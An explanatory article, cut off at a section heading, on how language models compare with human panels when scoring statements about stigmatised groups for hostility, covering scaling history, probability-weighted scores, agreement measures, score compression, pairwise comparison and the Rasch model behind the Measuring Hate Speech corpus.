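# How reliably language models score statements about stigmatised groups, compared with human panels

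## What does it mean to score a statement about a stigmatised group?

Scoring a statement about a social group means placing it on a numbered scale, usually according to how hostile, harmful or prejudiced it is. A rater might read "People who stammer should leave public speaking to others" and answer 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. For most of the past century the raters were people, such as students, trained coders or online workers. A researcher had several of them, together called a human panel, rate the same items independently and then averaged or compared their ratings. Since the early 2020s, researchers and companies have increasingly used large language models for this work. These are the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems, and they learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A language model that scores what people have written is called a model rater.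 *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) distinguishes a model rater from a judge model, which scores the answers of other language models.

### Stigma and attitude statements

Erving Goffman, the sociologist whose 1963 book started the modern study of stigma, described it as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting". He sorted such attributes into three groups. *Experiences of mental illness stigma, prejudice and discrimination*, a review of questionnaires, illustrates the first with physical disability, the second with mental illness and criminal conduct, and the third with race, gender and age. Later writers paid more attention to the people who do the discrediting. Link and Phelan (2001), in *Conceptualizing Stigma*, quote the psychologist Jennifer Crocker and colleagues, who wrote that a stigma conveys a social identity "that is devalued in a particular social context". An attribute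 devalued in one context can be prized in another, as crossed eyes were among the ancient Maya, who tried to produce them in their babies. Link and Phelan's own definition is more demanding. It requires that people label a difference, attach a stereotype to it and set "them" apart from "us"; that the labelled people lose status and suffer discrimination; and that the people doing the labelling have the power to bring this about. By this definition, an insult aimed at investment bankers is hardly stigmatising, because bankers lose little by it.

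A stigmatised group is a set of people who share an attribute that their society devalues, such as a mental illness, a criminal record or a minority religion. A statement's target group is the group it is about.

*From Traces to Measures* (Simons, Wong and colleagues, 2024) uses the usual psychological definition of an attitude as a positive or negative evaluation of some object. An attitude statement expresses such an evaluation, so accepting or rejecting it reveals something about a person's own attitude. Many sentences about a group are not attitude statements. For example, "Stammering is more common in boys than in girls" mentions a stigmatised group, but a reader can accept it as a fact without liking or disliking anybody.

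### Who uses the scores

Social media companies use these scores to moderate content. A classifier scores each post, and human reviewers look at the highest-scoring posts. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) simulated this process with 540,000 hand-labelled tweets.

People who audit language models for bias need scores for their test material. Two common collections, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, pair a "stereotypical" sentence with an "anti-stereotypical" one. Liu (2024), in *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language*, noticed that these labels are not comparable across pairs. For example, "The musician was very creative" is labelled a stereotype, while "Those suits can only be made by the Chinese tailor" is labelled an anti-stereotype. Liu had annotators pick the most and the least stereotypical sentence in each of 8,799 sets of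 four, then converted their choices into scores between −1 and 1 for 2,976 sentences.

Survey and text researchers want scores they can use in statistical analysis. One dataset in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) consists of free-text survey answers about immigration, which the models score for fear and anxiety. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) covers a related task, in which a model reads people's open-ended feedback and predicts how they rated their own experience.

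These users need different kinds of accuracy from the scores. A moderator acts when a score crosses a cut-off, so the absolute level of the scores has to be right. A political scientist who asks whether fear of immigration rises with age can still use scores that are all one point too high.

### Three requests that look alike

A request to score hostility is about the words of a statement, as in "From 1 to 5, how hostile is this statement towards people who stammer: *People who stammer should leave public speaking to others*?" The rater's own view of stammering should not affect the score. Questions about harm or prejudice are of the same kind, although the answers can differ from hostility scores. For example, "Do speak slowly to people who stammer, it takes them a while to follow" is kindly meant but still does some harm. The most elaborate instrument of this kind is the Measuring Hate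 Speech corpus, for which 11,143 people rated 50,070 online comments on ten questions, ranging from respect and insult to violence and genocide.

A description request asks what the group is like and contains no statement to assess, as in "From 1 to 5, how easily can a person who stammers hide it from a stranger?" Stigma researchers ask such questions to compare stigmas, and *Understanding stigma consciousness* uses a standard set of six dimensions: how easily people can conceal the attribute, whether they seem to have brought it on themselves, how lasting it is, how far it disrupts social contact, how unattractive others find it and how dangerous it seems. Some of these are close to plain fact, but perceived danger is mostly a matter of what people believe, and such beliefs can affect how they respond to someone. Link and Phelan describe a 1987 experiment in which people read descriptions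 of a person, half of them randomly labelled "former mental patient" and the rest "former back-pain patient". Readers who thought mental patients dangerous rejected the person more, but only when the label was "former mental patient".

An agreement request is a question about the rater's own opinion, such as "From 1 to 5, how far do you agree that people who stammer should leave public speaking to others?"

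A fair-minded person may well answer 3 to the hostility question and 1 to the agreement question about the same sentence. For the opposite sentence ("People who stammer make perfectly good teachers"), the answers become 1 for hostility and 5 for agreement. So a prompt that only tells a model to "rate this statement from 1 to 5" produces a number nobody can interpret, and a study that reads agreement scores as hostility scores can get the direction of its finding wrong.

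### Sorting statements and agreeing with them

The distinction between the hostility request and the agreement request is nearly a hundred years old. L. L. Thurstone used it in a two-stage procedure in *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928). The researcher first collected 100 to 150 opinions on an issue from volunteers and printed sources, edited them down to 80 or 100, and put each on a card. Two or three hundred judges then sorted the cards into eleven piles running from one extreme of opinion to the other, with only the two end piles and the neutral middle labelled. Thurstone did not ask the judges for their own opinions, which he called "another matter entirely". A statement's scale value is the median of the judges' placements, and the spread of those placements measures its ambiguity. A statement that some judges put in pile 3 and others in pile 9 is a poor marker of any position on the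 scale.

Thurstone measured attitudes only after this. He would pick twenty or thirty statements evenly spaced along the scale and give them to new respondents, who marked the ones they endorsed. Each respondent's position was the average scale value of the statements they had marked.

Hinckley's *The Influence of Individual Opinion on Construction of An Attitude Scale* (1932) applied the sorting method to 114 statements about the social position of Black Americans. Statements that placed Black Americans lowest went in pile I, and those that placed them highest went in pile XI. A language model does a very similar task today when a researcher gives it a list of statements to rate on a scale from unfavourable to favourable.

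Rensis Likert, another American psychologist, published a simpler method in 1932 that needed no judges. Respondents mark how far they agree with each statement, typically on five steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researcher reverses the numbers for the unfavourable statements and adds up the scores. Someone who gives the good-teachers sentence a 4 and the public-speaking sentence a 2 ends up with two 4s, because the 2 becomes a 4 on reversal. The total describes the person. Unlike Thurstone's sorting, Likert's method gives no separate measure of how extreme each sentence is. Modern papers call almost any five-step scale "Likert", including hostility scales, so the question respondents were asked is a better guide to what a scale measures than its name.

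### How a language model produces a number

Pointwise scoring means asking a model to assign a number to one item at a time. The prompt, which is the text given to the model, contains the instruction, the scale and the statement. The model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A single digit is normally one token, but some models split a two-digit number into two, so Licht and colleagues chose a scale from 1 to 9.

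For the position where the score should appear, the model computes a raw value z for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these values into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(token j) = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_k), with the sum over all tokens k.

Suppose the probabilities for the digits 1 to 5 come out as 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.10 and 0. There are now several ways to get a score. The software can take the likeliest digit, which is 3. It can draw a digit at random according to the probabilities, in which case the same prompt gives a 2 on about three runs in ten. Or it can compute the average of the digits, weighted by their probabilities:

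score = Σ s · P(s) / Σ P(s), with both sums over the numbers s on the scale.

Here that is 0.10 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.50 × 3 + 0.10 × 4 = 2.6. The division matters when the model gives some of the probability to tokens that are not on the scale, such as "The" or "I". *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) uses much the same calculation to score how hard a text is to read.

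The weighted average keeps information that is lost when only the likeliest digit is used. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods using judge models that had to identify the better of two answers, and the average did better in 92 of 120 cases. Much of its advantage came from ties, because two answers that both get a 7 as their likeliest digit can still have different averages. Identifying a better answer differs from rating hostility, but Licht and colleagues found the same advantage when models scored political texts. They also found that a larger model often puts nearly all its probability on one digit, in which case averaging adds little.

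Writing out reasoning before answering makes this worse. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o's probabilities on one test set had a standard deviation of 0.103 without written reasoning and 0.039 with it, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Reasoning also adds other digits to the output ("Step 2"), so the software has to find the one that gives the score. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of models that judge images and text, searches for the word "Score:" and reads the digit after it.

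Many studies have no access to token probabilities or do not use them. Sachdeva and Boudol collected the written answers of nine models to the hate speech questions. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, prompted GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to write down a probability for each category. They compared these probabilities with the votes of human annotators on 2,235 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, using a distance measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical. For Claude Sonnet 5, the distance was 0.178 with the full set of probabilities and 0.232 with only the top category. The full set also gave a smaller distance for the other two models. The probabilities a model writes down are therefore somewhat useful, even though they are not guaranteed to match its internal probabilities.

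### Measures of agreement

Pearson correlation (r) measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is the covariance of the two sets divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1. Adding two points to all of one rater's scores, or halving them all, leaves r unchanged.

Spearman correlation, written ρ, is the same calculation applied to ranks, where the lowest score becomes 1, the next lowest 2, and so on. It measures rank agreement, which is how closely two raters agree on the order of the items, whatever numbers they use. Sachdeva and Boudol built one hate speech scale from model ratings and another from human ratings. The two orderings of the comments had a ρ of 0.916, although the scales diverged at the severe end.

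The level difference is the average gap between two raters' scores on the same items. In Hinckley's study, scale values from white students hostile to Black Americans and from white students friendly to them correlated at .98, and the level difference was .27 of a pile.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement).

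For numerical scores, disagreement is the average squared gap between two ratings. Observed disagreement uses pairs of ratings of the same item, and expected disagreement uses pairs drawn from all the ratings. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and it can fall below 0 when raters disagree systematically. It is popular with panels because it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. A high alpha does not prove that the scale works. Sachdeva and Boudol's nine models reached 0.758 on the question about violence, even though their answers showed that the steps between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree" were out of order.

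Weighted kappa similarly measures agreement between two raters who use fixed categories. It penalises disagreements according to their size. With the common quadratic weights, a disagreement of two categories counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. Its chance level is based on how often each rater uses each category, whereas alpha's is based on everyone's pooled ratings.

None of these measures shows which rater is right. Simons and colleagues argue that human ratings are error-prone signs of something nobody can observe directly, so a model should agree with them fairly well, but maximising agreement is the wrong goal.

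### Five statements, worked through

Suppose a human panel and a model rate five statements for hostility from 1 to 5, with these results.

| Statement | Panel mean | Model score | Model score, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.6 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2.8 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 3.2 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 3.4 | 3 |

The model's score is always 2.4 plus one fifth of the panel's, so the points lie on a straight line and r is exactly 1. The order is identical, so ρ is also 1. Both sets average 3, so the level difference is 0. A paper that reported these three figures would make the model look like a perfect substitute for the panel.

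A moderator who removes every statement scoring 4 or more would remove D and E using the panel's ratings, but nothing using the model's, because none of the model's scores is above 3.4.

Krippendorff's alpha does reflect the problem. The squared gaps between panel and model are 2.56, 0.64, 0, 0.64 and 2.56, which average 1.28. The expected squared gap across all ten numbers is about 2.31, so alpha is 1 − 1.28/2.31, or 0.45. If the software rounds the model's scores to whole numbers, every statement gets a 3. Quadratic weighted kappa, with the panel's means as the other rater's categories, is then 0, and the correlations are undefined because the model's scores don't vary.

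In this case, a moderator who knew the formula could easily fix the problem by lowering the model's cut-off to 3.2, which would catch the same two statements as the panel. But finding the formula requires panel ratings for at least some of the statements, so the moderator would still need a panel.

About 0.29% of the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues studied were hateful. The best classifiers ranked them well, placing around half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores, but no cut-off gave both high precision (most flagged tweets are hateful) and high recall (most hateful tweets are flagged). This was because swearing and abuse aimed at no protected group scored as high as hate did, not because of a narrow range as in the invented example. Such tweets made up 38% of the top 0.5% on average. Lowering the cut-off to catch more hate therefore also flags more posts wrongly, and Tonneau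 and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide which posts a human reviewer reads first.

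## Where on the scale do model scores fall?

A model can put statements in the right order and still give them the wrong scores. Heaping means that scores pile up on a few numbers. Compression means that scores cover a narrower part of the scale than the comparison raters use, usually because the model avoids the ends. A model that gives almost every statement a 1 or an 8 on a nine-point scale is heaping, even though its scores span most of the scale, and the resulting ties make it impossible to tell which of the tied statements is worse. The model in the five-statement example compressed its scores into the range from 2.6 to 3.4 without repeating any of them.

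### Three collections of political texts

The fullest evidence on heaping comes from Licht and colleagues, who used three collections of American political texts. The first contains 334 answers to an open survey question about immigration, which trained online workers had compared for fear, anxiety or worry. The second contains 935 television advertisements from the 2008 Senate elections, compared for how negative they were about the candidates they mentioned. The third contains 3,499 statements from House committee hearings, compared for grandstanding (taking positions or attacking people instead of seeking information).

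The immigration collection is the closest of these to stigma, but it does not measure hostility. The models were instructed to score only fear and to disregard whether the writer disliked, resented or blamed immigrants.

The workers saw two texts at a time and picked the more fearful, negative or grandstanding one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method explained below, turned thousands of these choices into a position for each text. Licht and colleagues used these positions as the reference scale for judging the language models. Five models scored every text from 1 to 9: two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and three of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 7, 32 and 72 billion.

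None of the five reproduced the reference distribution for the immigration answers, which was symmetric, with one hump on each side of the midpoint. The Qwen models' scores were lopsided, especially those from the smallest model. The Llama scores had two humps but were not symmetric. On the advertisements, Llama-3.3-70B gave most texts either a 1 or an 8, which would mean that most American political advertising is either glowing or vicious. The workers' choices do not support this.

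The models also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha between them was often moderate at best, even for models from the same family. Since they scored the same texts, at most one of their score distributions could be right. A researcher who used only one model would not have seen this disagreement.

Those models date from 2024, but newer ones heap too. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade 2,284 answers to mathematics, science, programming and general prompts. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave 78.9% of the answers the top score, which could be fair if most of them were good. But on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58.5% of the same answers a 7.0, even though the top score was 7.2, so it evidently favoured the whole number. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found similar heaping at midpoints and whole numbers, with 44%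 to 67% of texts placed in the middle category for political leaning.

### Why the same numbers keep coming up

Some numbers appear much more often than others in models' training text. In Dolma, a large public collection, "25 percent" appears about five million times, while "24 percent" and "26 percent" appear about a million times each. Licht and colleagues suggest that such imbalances carry over into scores. *Benford's Curse* (2025) tested a version of this idea and found an excess of small digits in another training collection. It found a similar excess in the output of Mistral-7B, a small model, on number problems whose correct digits were evenly spread.

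This is good evidence that models learn preferences for certain numbers from text, but a general excess of small digits cannot explain why Llama-3.3-70B gave so many 8s. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) likewise reports a preference for 4 in a judge model. Any explanation must also allow for preferences that are specific to a model or to rating tasks.

One way to measure such a habit is to remove the text being scored. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, asked five small open models for random numbers within the range of a rating scale. A model with no number habits would give every number the same probability. When a model favoured some numbers, the researchers lowered the probability of those numbers in its real ratings and raised the others. In its full-strength form, the correction is:

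corrected weight of s = P(s) × U / R(s)

Here P(s) is the model's probability for the score s on a real item, R(s) is its probability for the same number when asked for a random one, and U is the probability each number would have if all were equally likely. On a five-point scale, U is 0.2. If a model picks 3 as its "random" number 60% of the time, the correction divides P(3) by three, and the software then rescales all the corrected values to add up to 1. The researchers tuned the strength of the correction on examples with known human scores.

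The results varied widely. When Llama-3.1-8B rated how similar two sentences were, its rank correlation with people rose from 0.07 to 0.47 after a correction measured with the task description in the prompt. For Qwen2.5-14B on the same task, it rose only from 0.816 to 0.821. When the models rated how helpful an answer was, the correction made little difference on average. A number habit can therefore badly distort a weak model's scores, but it accounts for little of the error in a better one. Asato and colleagues also found that the habits varied with the task and the range of the scale, so a correction measured on essays might not work on hate speech.

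A model's preference for certain numbers distorts its scores most when the model is overconfident, putting too much probability on a single number. Ideally, as survey answers become slightly more fearful, probability would move gradually from 5 to 6 and then to 7. If the model instead puts 98% on 6 for a long stretch of answers, they all get the same score. Licht and colleagues found something like this in the immigration answers. Both Llama models often gave 6 the highest probability, but that probability was usually much higher in the larger model.

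The overconfidence may come from later training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it on examples of good responses, which is called instruction tuning, and often on people's preferences between responses. A model's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version that also had preference training, which was significantly miscalibrated. The proposed reason is that text prediction and instruction tuning both reward accurate probabilities, while the preference method used in the study does not.

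*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found that instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than base models, whatever the chat format. A better model is not necessarily better calibrated, because later training can improve accuracy while harming calibration (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

All this evidence concerns questions with right and wrong answers, but there is no right answer to how fearful a response about immigration is on a scale from 1 to 9. Licht and colleagues also prompted only instruction-tuned models. Comparing these with their base versions would show whether the later training causes the heaping. For now, that explanation is plausible and fits what is known about calibration.

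### Averaging over the probabilities

The obvious remedy for heaping is a probability-weighted average of every digit on the scale. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to the digits 5, 6 and 7. The score is 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × 6 + 0.1 × 7 = 5.9. For another text, the probabilities might be 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, which gives 6.1. The most likely digit is 6 for both texts, so only the average distinguishes them.

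Wang and colleagues found that differences this small are often not just noise. When GPT-4o scored pairs of responses from 1 to 9, its most likely score was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs. Within those ties, the weighted average still identified the better response 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a scale with 99 numbers, ties rose slightly to 20%, and the model kept using the same few numbers.

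Licht and colleagues found that weighting improved the scores in nearly every test on the advertisements and the committee statements. The gains were less consistent on the immigration answers.

For the same reason, weighting scores by their probabilities adds little when a model is very confident. If the probabilities on 5, 6 and 7 are 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 for one text, its average is exactly 6. If they are 0, 0.98 and 0.02 for another, its average is 6.02. The second decimal place may preserve the order of the two texts, but on any graph both fall in the cluster of scores at 6.

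For the advertisements, Licht and colleagues measured rank agreement with Spearman's ρ and also calculated the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap between model and reference scores, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. With five scored examples in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B had almost the same ρ, at 0.90 and 0.92, but their errors were 0.25 and 0.17. Even after weighting, Llama's scores were bunched around 0, 0.9 and 1 because it had put nearly all its probability on one digit each time. Either model could be used to sort the advertisements, but Qwen is the better choice for measuring how much more negative one campaign was than another.

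A company may reveal too few token probabilities for researchers to recover the full distribution of scores. OpenAI's service returned only the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, and for more than 90% of texts at least one of the nine digits was missing. This may matter little when the missing probabilities are tiny.

### Comparing statements in pairs

In pairwise comparison, the rater sees two texts and says which has more of some quality, without giving either a number. This suits people well, because two people who disagree about what deserves a 7 may still agree about which of two statements is worse.

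The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns the choices into scores. It gives each text i a position z_i on a scale and assumes that the probability of picking text i over text j depends only on the distance between them:

P(i over j) = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_i) + exp(z_j))

If two texts have the same position, each has a 50% chance of being picked over the other. If raters pick statement A over statement B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, so A lies ln 3, or about 1.10, above B. If they also pick B over C three times out of four, A lies about 2.20 above C, and the model predicts odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, for A over C, even if nobody has compared those two. Real choices conflict, so the software finds the positions that make all the choices together most probable.

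Because of this chaining, raters don't have to see every pair. The 334 immigration answers form 55,611 possible pairs, and the workers judged only 6,489. Judging that many is still far more work than scoring each answer once.

Positions on a Bradley-Terry scale have no natural zero, because adding 5 to all of them changes none of the probabilities. The scale can show which statement in a batch is the most hostile, but not whether it is hostile at all. To judge that, a moderator would have to include some statements with a known level, such as comments that a panel has already placed just above the threshold for hostility.

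Language models also have their own bias in pairwise comparison, since their choice can depend on which text comes first or is labelled "1". Licht and colleagues presented each pair in four layouts and averaged the results. In one example, the probability of choosing the same text was 0.996, 0.301, 0.803 and 0.651 across the four layouts, with an average of 0.69. A study that used only one layout could have reported near-certainty or the opposite choice.

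The table compares the remedies. Each cell gives ρ against the human reference scale (higher is better), followed by the root mean squared error in brackets (lower is better). Both prompting methods used Qwen-2.5-72B with five worked examples.

| Method | Fear of immigration | Negative advertising | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 0.84 (0.16) | 0.87 (0.19) | 0.56 (0.19) |
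| Weighted pointwise scoring | 0.87 (0.20) | 0.92 (0.17) | 0.66 (0.29) |
| Small model fine-tuned on 1,000 pairs | 0.83 (0.23) | 0.88 (0.20) | 0.70 (0.21) |
| Small model fine-tuned on 2,000 pairs | 0.89 (0.19) | 0.89 (0.19) | 0.73 (0.22) |

Pairwise comparison produced better measurements than taking the model's most likely digit, but weighting removed its advantage in ordering the texts. Across the five models, weighted pointwise scoring with examples ordered them about as well as pairwise comparison or better, with much less computation. In two of the three collections, however, the pairwise scores from Qwen-2.5-72B were closer to the reference in the distances between texts. This may be partly because the reference is also a Bradley-Terry scale and so tends to have a similar shape.

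Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the task. Licht and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula to train a model to give a higher score to whichever text the workers had picked. The trained model then scored texts one at a time, without further comparisons. The small model in the table, DeBERTa-v3-large, has roughly a hundredth as many parameters as the large prompted models. With 1,000 pairs it beat the best prompted model at ordering the committee statements and came fairly close on the other two collections. With 2,000 pairs it was ahead on two of the three. Training the same model on finished scores instead of pairs needed more data.

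A researcher with no human labels does best with a large model, a few examples and weighted scores. A researcher who can pay for a couple of thousand human comparisons can probably do as well or better by fine-tuning a small model, which is also cheap to run.

The human reference has errors of its own. In Licht and colleagues' study, four people judged 60 pairs of immigration answers on which the workers' scale and Qwen-2.5-72B strongly disagreed, without knowing which ordering came from which source. The majority sided with the model on 41 pairs and with the workers' scale on one, and neither won a majority on the other 18. Two of the four judges co-wrote the study, and the pairs were extreme cases. Even so, the size of the model's lead suggests that 0.87 understates how well it ordered the answers.

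### Is compression general?

Several studies from 2026, on subjects including clock drawings, customer surveys and school essays, report that models rarely use the ends of a scale. Some suggest that this is a general property of language models.

The clearest example of models giving too few extreme scores comes from clock drawings. Doctors screen for dementia by asking patients to draw a clock showing ten past eleven, and score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on 597 such drawings, about 100 for each score. The models gave too few 0s and 5s and too many 1s and 4s. Giving GPT-5 thirty example drawings, five for each score, did not correct this, and neither did removing the clinical language from the prompt. GPT-5 was still within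 one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, so the usual accuracy figure did not show the problem.

The limits of the scale can explain some of this, but they don't prevent a rater from using the ends about as often as people do. A drawing that deserves a 0 can only get a score that is right or too high, so any uncertain rater's errors at the ends of the scale will be towards the middle. Zhang and colleagues trained an image model on other clock drawings, from which it learned how often people use the ends. Its scores closely followed the human distribution, even though the same limits applied to it.

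In *MAGIC* (2025), a model's scores for aspects of an essay also stayed near the average, while human markers used the full range.

In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026), GPT-4.1 read what about 10,000 baseball fans had written about a day at the stadium and predicted the rating from 0 to 10 that each fan had given. On average, its predictions were 1.20 too high for ratings of 0 to 2, 1.23 too low for 3 to 6, 1.64 too low for 7 and 8, and 0.76 too low for 9 and 10, although ρ was 0.86. The errors at the two ends are consistent with compression, but a simple pull towards the middle would not produce the errors in between.

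Much of the gap came from what the fans chose to write about. Some rated the day a 10 but complained about the parking, and a person who saw only the text might well have misjudged the rating too. In the follow-up study, *The signal is the ceiling*, capable models came within one point of the fan's rating for 83% to 86% of clearly positive texts, but for only 42% to 44% of texts that mentioned practical problems.

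In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) makes the broadest claim, that compressed ratings are a general property of language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 345 survey answers and then rated them. Its rating errors had a variance of 0.21, against 0.87 for a method that matches each answer to the most similar of five reference sentences. GPT-4o's errors in rating the same answers had nearly the same low variance. Pichardo's conclusion does not follow from these results, because an accurate rater's errors would also vary little. In the same work's accuracy tests, Claude matched the expected rating 87% of the time, compared with 65% to 67% for the matching method. The comparison included no human panel, so it can't show whether the models used less of the scale than people do.

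Studies that sort items by their human scores are also prone to regression to the mean. An essay's human score depends partly on its quality and partly on luck, such as whether the marker was strict. The lowest-scoring essays include a disproportionate number of unlucky ones, so another marker, human or machine, will on average rate them higher. The same marker will on average rate the highest-scoring ones, which tend to have been lucky, lower. Any second rater can therefore seem to compress the scale.

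In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models scored 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average they scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Taken at face value, this is severe compression, but each essay had only one human score, so luck in that score could account for some of it.

Sunkavalli then tested the models on four sets of American essays, each marked by two trained people. Sunkavalli used the first marker's scores only to sort the essays from weak to strong, and compared the models with the second marker, whose random errors did not affect the sorting. On two of the sets, all eleven models still available showed compression, meaning that their scores fell further below the second marker's as the essays got better. A third set showed no compression. On the fourth, which consisted of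 long narratives, the typical model's scores were more spread out than the second marker's.

Models do not always compress the scale. In the best test of this, the same models compressed it for some essays and stretched it for others, so a fixed aversion to extreme numbers can't be the whole explanation. Compression also depends on the model, as the Llama and Qwen scores for the same advertisements show. Results from work closer to stigma are mixed. Models rarely gave the top score in StereoTales, a study of stereotypes, but in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), people's ratings of bias were more compressed than the models' ratings.

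Studies of clock drawings and essays are also an uncertain guide to how models score statements about stigmatised groups, because the scales work differently. An average essay belongs near the middle of a quality scale, but an ordinary sentence about people who stammer belongs at the bottom of a hostility scale. A pull towards the middle would make harmless sentences look mildly hostile, and a large number of 1s might be correct. Developers also train models to be careful with abusive language, which could push scores for slurs upwards, and scoring clock drawings would not test for that effect. These studies also have no target groups, so they can't show whether a model compresses its scores more for statements about one group than for statements about another, which would make attacks on the first group look milder.

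Sunkavalli's method would work for hostility ratings too. A researcher could split a human panel in half at random, sort the statements by one half's average score, and compare the model with the other half, separately for each target group. If the gap changed steadily from the mildest statements to the most hostile, adding a fixed number of points to every model score would not correct it.

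## Do models call a comment hateful more readily than people do?

Two raters can rank a hundred comments in the same order, from least to most hateful, and still disagree about how many are hateful. One may call a mild insult hateful, while the other uses the label only for slurs. The point at which a rater switches to the more hateful answer is the rater threshold. A model with a lower threshold than the panel it replaces will flag comments that the panel would not have flagged.

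Counting flags is a poor way to compare thresholds, because a rater who flags many comments may just have read worse ones. Sachdeva and Boudol avoided this problem by placing nine models on a scale already fixed by human ratings.

### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

The human scale comes from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) describe in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*. They built it from comments posted on YouTube, Twitter and Reddit between March and August 2019. A random sample would have contained very little hate speech, which they estimate makes up less than 1% of online comments, so they used a rough classifier to guess how hateful each comment was and heavily over-sampled both the hateful and friendly ends. American workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk then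 rated the resulting 50,070 comments.

The workers answered up to ten questions about each comment, most of them on a five-point scale. They judged whether its sentiment was negative and whether it was disrespectful, insulting or humiliating towards the group. They also judged whether it attacked or defended the group, described the group as inferior, or dehumanised it, for example by comparing its members to an animal. Two more questions covered calls for violence against the group and calls for the deliberate killing of a large number of its members. For the tenth question, they judged whether the comment contained hate speech, using a definition provided.

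Each batch held 26 comments. Twenty were ordinary comments, each rated by about four people. The other six came from a reference set of 70 comments that the researchers had picked by hand as clear examples of levels ranging from support to genocide. Hundreds of people rated each reference comment. This overlap makes thresholds measurable, because if one worker gives low ratings to reference comments that others rate highly, the cause is probably the worker rather than the batch.

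People found the task difficult. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, below 0.5 on all the questions as first asked. Kennedy and colleagues dropped about a quarter of the workers because their answers looked too random or too uniform, or because they failed to notice target groups. They also merged answer options that people had used inconsistently, which reduced the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide from five options to two.

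### The Rasch model

Kennedy and colleagues turned the answers into a scale with a many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It is a relative of the Bradley-Terry model, with more terms. For comment n, question i and rater j, it compares the probability P of answer k with the probability of the next milder answer, k − 1:

log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

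The left side is a log-odds, which is 0 when both answers are equally likely and positive when the more hateful one is more likely. The right side has four terms.

- θ_n is the hate speech score of the comment. A more hateful comment gets more hateful answers from everybody.
- δ_i is the difficulty of the question, meaning how hateful a comment has to be before people answer "yes" to it. In the 2020 results, difficulty rose from −2.62 for negative sentiment through 0.61 for dehumanisation and 0.86 for hate speech to 3.11 for genocide.
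- α_j is the rater threshold. A rater with a high threshold needs a worse comment before moving up an answer.
- τ_k is the extra difficulty of one particular step, such as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree".

The Rasch literature calls α "severity", which often misleads readers at first. The word suits exam marking, where a severe examiner gives low marks. Here a low mark is a low hate rating, so a "severe" rater flags fewer comments as hateful. If a paper reports low severity for language models, it means that they flag more.

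For example, one reference comment that swears at an immigrant and tells them to learn the language scored 1.18 in 2020. Suppose the dehumanisation question has two answers, so τ is 0, and the rater's threshold is also 0. The log-odds of a "yes" are then 1.18 − 0.61 = 0.57, which gives a 64% chance. For a rater with a threshold of 1, the log-odds are −0.43 and the chance is 39%. The first rater's chance of answering "yes" to the genocide question is lower, at about 13%.

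The terms only add and subtract, so the model assumes that a rater is equally strict on every question and about every target group. Sachdeva and Boudol tested that assumption by adding terms for particular questions and groups. If an added term is far from zero, the rater treats that question or group differently from the rest.

### Nine models on the human scale

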